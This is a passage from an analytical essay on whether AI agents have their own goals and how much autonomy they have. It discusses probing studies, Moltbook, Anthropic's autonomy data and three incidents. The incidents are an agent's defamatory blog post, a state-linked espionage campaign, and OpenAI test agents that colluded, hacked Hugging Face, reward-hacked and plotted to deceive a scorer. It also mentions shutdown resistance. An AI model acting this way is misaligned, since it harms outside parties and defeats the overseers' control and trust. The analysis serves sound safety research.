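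Ambiguity may not explain every case, because Summerfield and colleagues describe a report in which models sometimes overrode a shutdown command despite an explicit instruction not to. The dessert comparison suggests a control. If models resisted shutdown more often than they disobeyed equally clear instructions about desserts, something about shutdown itself would need explaining.

The criticism is strong against claims that models have hidden final goals, but it does little to weaken the claim that they choose their own means, which Summerfield and colleagues accept. They write that agents already form goals nobody told them to adopt, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. Some later work meets their methodological demands better than the scheming studies did. For example, Wang and colleagues compared tedious with creative tasks and randomised the order of the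 options.

### Looking for goals inside the network

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it represents an outcome or has just learned which response usually follows a prompt. Researchers can look for a representation of the outcome in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model already represented words that could end it. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line leading to a different rhyme. The planned word therefore influenced the words before it, as a subgoal should. But the plan covered only one line, and a person had asked for the poem.

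Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied behaviour closer to an agent's pursuit of a goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, text maps of simple mazes and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain layouts.

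When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency from training was competing with the assigned goal. Nobody had given the model the goal of collecting keys, but a habit like this is probably not a goal of its own either.

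The researchers then trained probes, small networks that recover information from a model's activations. One probe could reconstruct a rough map of the maze, with about 70 per cent of squares correct. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the model's position and the goal within two squares of their true locations on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58 per cent would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. A person trying to get home with a bad map can make the same kind of mistake. The 58 per cent figure slightly overstates how many errors the map explains, because in an open maze two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a move can fit the wrong map by luck.

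Another probe predicted the model's moves. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the probe identified the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. It predicted an exact sequence of five moves best from activations before the reasoning, but was right only 7 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the model had some information about its later route, but not a detailed plan.

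A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to move the represented position of the agent or the goal. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at particular places in the text. The evidence that the represented goal *causes* the moves, as Davidson's theory requires for intentional action, is therefore preliminary.

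### Having a goal or playing a character who has one

Even if a model represents a goal and that goal causes its behaviour, the goal might belong to a character the model is playing. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues argued in 2023 that we should understand a chatbot as playing a role. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a person has to think of an object and stick to it, but a language model can answer every question without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits the same clues. The researchers describe such a model as maintaining many possible characters at once, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

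Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in the scheming experiments to an actor. An actor can improvise a gangster who betrays his friends, but the performance isn't evidence that he wants to betray anyone, and it doesn't predict what he will do after the play. Similarly, a model that blackmails an employee in a fictional company may be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event.

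The comparison is imperfect, because an actor has desires of his own offstage. If a model has no desires apart from its characters, calling its conduct a performance does not reveal any truer goals behind it. Ajayi and colleagues also cite work in which a model's character corresponded to stable internal representations that affected many aspects of its behaviour. A model playing a character might therefore still have a lasting disposition to act as that character would.

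To tell whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it is playing, researchers would have to change the character and keep the opportunity to act on the goal the same. If they suspected that a model had the goal of staying in operation, they could cast it as a devoted assistant, as an engineer whose job is to retire old systems, and as a fictional robot that wants to be switched off. Each version would offer the same easy way to prevent the shutdown, and none would hint that the model should do something dramatic. If the goal belonged to the character, the model should resist only in roles that suit resistance, whereas a goal of its own should lead it to resist even when doing so was out of character.

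Persistence alone would not show that a model has a goal, because a reflex can persist too. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the model should find another method if researchers block its usual one, and stop trying if they guarantee the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should also predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a spurious one predicts it only in the conditions where researchers first observed it. The most convincing result would combine these behavioural tests with evidence from inside the network. If researchers found a representation of the goal while the model played one character, and altering it changed what the model did as a quite different character, it would be hard to argue that the goal was only part of the role.

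Existing results are mixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which people deploy a model changes its preferences and values, as the role-play view predicts. But Wang and colleagues found an aversion to tedious tasks across model families, which looks more like a lasting trait. They could test this further by repeating their experiments with the models cast as bored clerks and enthusiastic proofreaders. This need not be expensive, since the original tests of all 20 models cost about $800.

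No version of this test can determine whether goals belong to the model or to a character it plays if developers have trained one character so thoroughly that it shows through in every role. Many companies want such an assistant. With an assistant like that, the distinction would matter little in practice, like the distinction between a man and a part he has played since infancy. The goals would be stable, and the model might pursue them by methods nobody had foreseen, but it would still be unclear whether the model endorsed them.

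## Observation of deployed agents: how much do people contribute?

Two large datasets include evidence of how much people steer agents in everyday use, which laboratory experiments do not measure. One comes from Moltbook, where anyone could read the agents' posts but researchers could not see what the owners had typed. The other comes from Anthropic, which records both what users type to its coding agent and how the agent responds.

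### Moltbook and its owners

Agents on Moltbook post in topical communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. An agent's owner describes its personality in a file named SOUL.md. The site supplies another file, SKILL.md, which contains instructions to wait at least four hours between visits and suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". An agent that nobody had prompted for a week could therefore still be writing about a topic the site's designers had suggested.

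People could also write posts on Moltbook themselves. At the end of January, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register any number of agents with a short script. A person could also post as an agent by sending an ordinary web request, because the site did not check whether an "agent" was a program. Wiz concluded that the site largely consisted of people operating fleets of bots.

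Most registered agents never posted anything, so the ratio of 88 agents per owner can mislead. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented between the launch and 6 October, about 12 per cent of the registered number. Li, whose data cover the first fourteen days, identified 18,651 owner accounts and 55,932 active agents, about three per owner. Someone who owns 88 agents also doesn't necessarily write their posts. If anything, the more agents a person runs, the less likely she is to be dictating to each of them.

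More importantly, Wiz found that people could post on Moltbook undetected, so a post there is not by itself evidence of what an agent does when left alone. Some research on the site doesn't account for this. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop".

### Detecting prompts from the timing of posts

Li tried to identify human prompting from timestamps, since prompts disrupt the regular timing that the heartbeat gives an agent's posts. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

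Suppose that two accounts each post five times between nine in the morning and one o'clock that night:

| | Agent left alone | Agent prompted by its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 09:00, 13:00, 17:00, 22:00, 01:00 | 09:00, 09:30, 10:00, 21:00, 01:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 11, 4 |
| Average gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | √((0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4) ≈ 0.71 | √((12.25 + 12.25 + 49 + 0)/4) ≈ 4.29 |
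| Coefficient of variation | 0.71/4 ≈ 0.18 | 4.29/4 ≈ 1.07 |

Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Li excluded comments, because agents often write them in response to others, and required at least five posts per account. Li first published the analysis on 7 February and extended it from ten to fourteen days of data in a revision five days later. In the revised version, 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify, while the other 82 per cent of active agents had not. Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as ambiguous.

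Irregular timing can have causes other than prompting. An agent may wake at even intervals but not post every time. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its coefficient will be about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.71, and it would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. Random skipping of this kind cannot push the score above 1, but a long gap can, such as when someone closes the laptop running the agent for the weekend.

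Regular timing is also ambiguous. The median account with regular timing posted 11.3 times a day, although the four-hour minimum between visits allows only about six visits a day. Many of these accounts were therefore probably not following the site's schedule, and some may have been running their owners' scripts.

Li mainly used an outage to check the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reopened on 3 February. (The start time in Li's methods section would make it 68 hours, but 44 fits the start date of 1 February that Li gives elsewhere.) The site had reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after reopening, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively operating the irregular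 accounts.

The outage alone could have produced this result. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would have a coefficient of about 1.5 because of the single 44-hour gap, so it would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in, agents that had posted before it and came back promptly would look irregular regardless of who wrote their posts, while agents that joined afterwards would not. This may also help explain why regular accounts made up 47.9 per cent of those active on 3–6 February in Li's separate analysis of those days.

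Li also gives conflicting accounts of the restart. Li writes in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that agents on their heartbeat resumed before people re-engaged. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return is mainly evidence that its owner was attentive, and an attentive owner does not necessarily dictate posts.

The other evidence for the classification is mixed. Promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' Twitter accounts were unrelated to how regularly agents posted. But when Li grouped posts by meaning, those from irregular accounts were concentrated in promotional and spam clusters, while those from regular accounts were spread more evenly across technical, philosophical and social ones. Li calls this independent validation, though it is hard to reconcile with the finding that promotional wording was unrelated to timing.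 Li acknowledges that no accounts were known to be prompted or unprompted, and suggests controlled experiments. A researcher could, for example, run fifty agents, prompt half of them, and check whether the method identified which ones were prompted.

Even a correct classification would show only that nobody prompted a post just before it appeared. That would be evidence that the agent operated autonomously, but not that it had a goal. For example, four accounts on Moltbook together wrote 131,399 comments, 32 per cent of all those in Li's initial sample, almost entirely on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the flood to one person running a script. That person could not have written each comment by hand, but presumably decided to flood the site.

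### The origins of the viral posts

Li also investigated six themes that had made headlines. For each one, Li used keywords to find the earliest matching post and looked up the timing of the account behind it. Li then compared how common the theme was before and after the outage, assuming that themes people were promoting would decline when reconnecting took effort.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share of posts before and after the outage | Li's verdict |
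|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% | Probably human |
| The lobster religion, "Crustafarianism" | Irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between (0.88) | 0.43% → 0.06% | Probably human, because of the decline |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Not classifiable | 17.2% → 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
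| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 0.75% → 0.48% | Mixed |

Li concludes that these narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and emphasises that none of them began with a clearly autonomous account. But few accounts counted as autonomous. If the four originators whose timing Li could classify had been picked at random, the chance that none would post regularly enough to count as autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent, so the result is unsurprising.

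The first post to match a keyword may also have little to do with the posts that later went viral. The first "consciousness" post, for example, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. A theme can also decline because its novelty has worn off. Li attributes the decline of "my human" posts to a disruption of the site's suggestions, but similar declines in other themes to the loss of human effort.

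Tracing individual posts gives better evidence. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that they came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. People were probably behind some of Moltbook's famous posts, but the share they wrote or requested is unknown.

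The public reaction had a precedent. In 2017, Facebook researchers adjusted the parameters of an experiment with negotiating chatbots, and many reports wrongly claimed that the company had shut it down because the bots had gone rogue. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that people were again ascribing intentionality and agency to bots.

### Group patterns that nobody planned

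The Moltbook data are more informative about the agents as a group. De Marzo and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week during the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

In many respects, the agents' collective behaviour resembled that of people on social media. A few posts attracted most of the attention, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Votes were an exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments receives about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it received only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for this difference, including unpopular content and the author's standing, and ruled them all out.

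They could not verify how autonomous the agents were, but argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people controlled individual interactions. This is a good reason to doubt that people dictated most of the comments, but not that they dictated the few posts that became famous. Crude automation can also produce a high volume of activity. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, and these posts held about half of all the comments collected.

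A group can behave in an orderly way without anyone planning it, as traffic does when it bunches into jams. A later case is clearer than Moltbook on this point, because the surviving record includes what each agent could see before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examined thousands of agents taking a timed test in June 2026. The agents found they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments they ran in, and used it to help one another pass, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

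The researchers modelled the agents as simply copying whatever they happened to see. With one adjustable number for each type of decision, these models reproduced how many agents gathered on a page, which fragments they used to build their names, and how consistent each page was internally while differing from the others. This counts against the claim that people must be behind any behaviour that looks organised. It also makes organised behaviour weak evidence that agents share an aim, because copying alone produces much of the same structure.

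### Real causes and real effects

In *Moltbook*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes judging an agent's statement by whether the statement has real causes and real effects. This test doesn't require deciding whether the agent is conscious.

Suppose an agent posts that it hates its life because its owner is making it build a cryptocurrency site. We could look for real causes by checking whether the agent is building such a site, and whether it complains more when the project has more bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. We could then let it choose its next project. If agents that have complained about cryptocurrency sites tend to pick something else, Alexander thinks it is natural to describe them as annoyed by such work, whether or not they feel anything.

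Looking for real effects means checking what agents do off the site. If an agents' religion forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath, one can check whether its followers stop using tools in their ordinary work that day. If agents lament losing their memories, one can check whether any of them builds software that changes how their memory works. Alexander imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the bank and overthrows the mayor, by which time it hardly matters to the townspeople whether he is still acting.

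Alexander's test improves on arguments about whether agents are "only" playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues objected that an actor's performance does not predict what he will do after the play. The test checks whether an agent's performance predicts what it will do later. For judging risk, a statement that changes what an agent does with someone's files deserves more attention than a frightening manifesto that has no effect on the agent's behavior.

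But a statement can pass the test without expressing a goal of the agent's own. Eudaemon_0, one of Moltbook's best-known agents, campaigned for encrypted messaging that would hide agents' conversations from people. This alarmed human observers until they learned that the agent's user had created the messaging app it was promoting. The campaign had a real cause and might have had real effects, but the cause was apparently the user's project. Astral Codex Ten describes the case as excessive loyalty, perhaps with some direct human puppeteering.

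Moltbook's public data are not enough to apply the test, because they contain only what the agents posted. Researchers would need logs of the agents' other work and of their owners' instructions.

### How long coding agents work unattended

Anthropic has logs of this kind for its own models, and its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of them. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, including a sample of 500,000. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

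They measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

The rise was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that growing trust among users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

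The length of a run is a rough measure of autonomy of operation, since a faster model may finish the same job sooner, and a worse measure of how much the agent decides. Suppose one programmer supplies a ten-page specification that names every function, and the agent works through it for forty minutes. Another types "find out why the site is slow", and the agent spends three minutes deciding what to examine and how to fix it. The shorter run involves more autonomy of means, despite involving less autonomy of operation.

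### Approvals, interruptions and questions

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Judging by approvals alone, people seem to supervise less as they gain experience.

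But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic points out that experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction.

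The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of these stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and only 5 per cent of interruptions were to change what they wanted, so most of these exchanges were about how to do the task.

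Anthropic describes such questions as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but it also trains Claude to ask them and says that product features may affect how often it does. The developer therefore partly decides how restrained the agent is, as a company may do for an employee when it requires her to consult a manager.

In the sample of tool calls from customers' agents, 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, with 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected a person, for instance when the text it was processing included someone's message. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

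Anthropic concludes that the autonomy agents exercise is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) later announced that on most plans an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action by default. A user who leaves the settings alone now gives the agent more autonomy of operation than she did in January, even if neither she nor the model has changed. The earlier approval figures therefore describe a default that no longer applies to many users.

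The finding that autonomy is "co-constructed" supports Feng and colleagues' view that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. The term does not mean that the three collaborate in Bratman's sense, since a default setting has no intentions to share.

### Who decides what to do and how to do it

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured more directly who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

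On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per prompt, and sometimes more than a hundred. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. It also rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five for novices to twelve for experts. People who understand a task well apparently delegate more of it, perhaps because they can say precisely what they want.

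These figures roughly fit the distinction between autonomy of means and autonomy of ends. Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, and some of these may have concerned what the user was asking for, just as the inbox agent had to decide what "clear" meant. But choosing an approach is still choosing a means, and the user began each session for her own purpose. The percentages also give every decision the same weight. If a user decides to build a payroll system and leaves twenty file names to Claude, she has made only one of the twenty-one decisions, even though hers is the reason for the other twenty.

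Both studies have the weakness that a company is measuring its own product, largely with its own model as the judge. Anthropic checked some classifications against automatic records. For example, more than 90 per cent of the sessions that Claude labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. It is harder to check who made a decision, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the transcripts are private. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions, such as its advice that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

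The June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types the prompts. Anthropic says that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity and that finding a way to measure it is a priority for future work. Non-interactive use presumably includes agents that start on a timer while their owners are asleep, which are the most like the agents on Moltbook.

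## Incident reports: who chose the ends and who chose the means?

When an agent causes harm, investigators sometimes publish both what its operator asked for and what the agent did. Moltbook's public data never included what operators asked for. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to ask who set the goal, who chose the means, who could have intervened, and whether the agents intended what happened.

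### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that coding agents had been sending projects like his a surge of poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes.

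In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement. According to the programmer Willison (2026), it was responding to a request the project had labelled a "good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post also accused him of hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologised.

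The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. In a post preserved by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh adds that the operator switched between models from several providers so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack.

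In a statement Shambaugh quoted, the operator described giving the agent a broad assignment to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told the agent to blog about its work. When the agent reported back, the operator usually answered in a few words and left it to respond as it liked. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

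Shambaugh also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It contained instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, and not let people or other AI systems bully it. Another instruction, crudely worded, was not to be obnoxious. The operator could not say how some of these lines got into the file, which the agent could edit.

If this account is true, it is a striking example of autonomy of means: the operator set the goal of contributing code, and the agent chose to pursue it, or at least to react to a setback, by attacking a maintainer. It is unclear what end the post served, since insulting a maintainer is a poor way to get code accepted. The agent might have been following its standing instruction to push back rather than working on the coding task. Or the model might have written what rejected contributors often write in such disputes, many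 of which are probably in its training text.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests how to separate these explanations. An experimenter could rerun the agent with the same rejection, but tell it that another maintainer had already agreed to accept the code. If it still wrote the post, it was not writing to get the code accepted. Deleting the lines about standing its ground would test the second explanation. The experimenter would also need to know which model was running that day, because the operator habitually switched models.

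The operator could have intervened at any time, and so bears more of the human responsibility than the phrase "social experiment" suggests. Shambaugh could reject the code but not stop the agent. The model providers could have cut it off, but the operator had set it up so that each provider saw only part of its activity. Longterm Wiki's summary of Shambaugh's first post presents the case as harm without malicious human intent. The operator may not have been malicious, but giving an unsupervised agent a blog and telling it not to back down made a post like the agent's more likely.

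All of this depends on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying that they ordered the attack. Shambaugh considered whether someone had ordered it, but thought it more likely that the agent had acted unprompted, partly because its account had been active around the clock. Like the timing of posts on Moltbook, that activity is evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have sent it instructions during that time.

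### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

People set the goal in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They selected the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what data to take.

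The percentage is closer to a measure of the agent's labour than of its autonomy, although many readers took it to measure autonomy. If an agent performs 850 of a campaign's 1,000 steps and people perform the other 150, the agent's share is 85 per cent. If a new version of the agent splits each of its steps into two, it performs 1,700 of 1,850 steps, or about 92 per cent. Its share has risen by seven points, although people still make every decision they made before. Anthropic's later figures for decisions in coding sessions have the same weakness.

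Another way to measure the human share is to ask what would have happened if one party had withdrawn. Without the people, the campaign would have had no targets and would have halted at the next approval. The group could still have spied on somebody without the agent, but it would have needed more staff or more time. We can therefore learn a good deal from the figure of 80 to 90 per cent about how much a small team can now do, but very little about whose project it was.

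The percentage also does not measure how much of the method the agent chose. An agent that performs 85 per cent of the steps might be following a detailed plan from its operators, or it might be devising the plan as it goes. Anthropic says Claude did some of the planning, such as deciding which weaknesses to pursue, within a framework that the group had built around it. Outsiders cannot check how much of the planning Claude did, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs.

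The group also deceived Claude by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and by dividing the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless separately. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar posing as the householder intends to open the door, but not to help with a burglary. Similarly, Claude might have had the goal, in the minimal sense, of getting into a system without representing the result as espionage. In that case, the intention to spy belonged entirely to the people, even though they performed only a small share of the steps.

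The operators could have stopped the campaign at each approval, and Anthropic could stop it by closing their accounts, as it did after detecting the activity. The operators also had to check Claude's work because, according to Anthropic, it frequently overstated its findings, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Claude was therefore less independent of its operators than its share of the steps suggests.

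### The Hugging Face incident

GTG-1002's agents attacked organisations that people had told them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both from August, describe what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

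OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting one specified weakness in a practice target. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. OpenAI meant the agents to work without contact with one another. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

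ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a software service they all used, and asked them for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

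Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without performing the exploit. Submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and their reasoning took it for granted that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents began looking for ways to deceive a scorer that did not exist, and some proposed that files on Hugging Face might reveal how it worked. About 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked on 11 July. (Social Europe's figure of 1,200 attackers is the number that used the message board.)

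Wijk and colleagues used software to label the reasons that 100 of the agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
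| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

When the software had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI instead emphasizes the solutions, describing the agents as cheating by trying to find them online. Wijk and colleagues doubt that solutions were the main reason, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. On either account, the attack was a subgoal of passing a test that OpenAI had set.

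The agents also gave one another subgoals. One agent with a far larger computing budget than most became an organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. The assignments could not make the attack legitimate because, on Ferreira's theory of mandates, none of these agents had any authority over Hugging Face to pass on.

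People had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or what it meant.

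Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but do not know why. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests only on 20 July. The agents could have alerted someone themselves, but in all the transcripts Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting what was going on, and none in which it tried.

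OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, so the test was formally supervised. But the agents had a great deal of autonomy of operation, because the people who could have intervened did not know there was anything to stop.

### Obedience or initiative?

Writing in Social Europe, Fernández-Macías interprets the incident as obedience. He argues that the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, and he dismisses the few refusals to take part as random variation. He is equally unimpressed by the agents that "sacrificed" themselves for the others, since such systems routinely create and end copies of themselves and OpenAI had trained these models to cooperate. The word "sacrifice", he argues, only reflects the human-sounding language that developers build into the models.

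Others saw something new. Julie Nicholson of the IT company Advania UK told Infosecurity Magazine that she was most struck by how human the agents' behaviour had become. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join, so that people could honour it. The case for this view rests on three things the agents did without being instructed to: they organised themselves, tried to conceal what they had done, and acknowledged, when giving reasons for continuing, that it was wrong.

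OpenAI's agents broke an explicit rule of the task for the sake of the score, so "obedience" doesn't quite describe what they did. A student told to translate a passage without a dictionary might break into the staff room to find out how her teacher marks translations. She would not have done it without the exam, but she is not obeying the teacher. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often acknowledged breaking the rule. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself says that messages from other agents "caused those models to deviate from their goal", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they stayed wholly focused on the goals people had defined for them.

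The agents' training better supports Fernández-Macías's position. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had often earned rewards for getting round obstacles by forbidden means. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. Agents also learned to leave messages for one another where no one had provided a channel, and the more serious forms of this increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents were generalising from exercises in which cooperation was allowed and useful.

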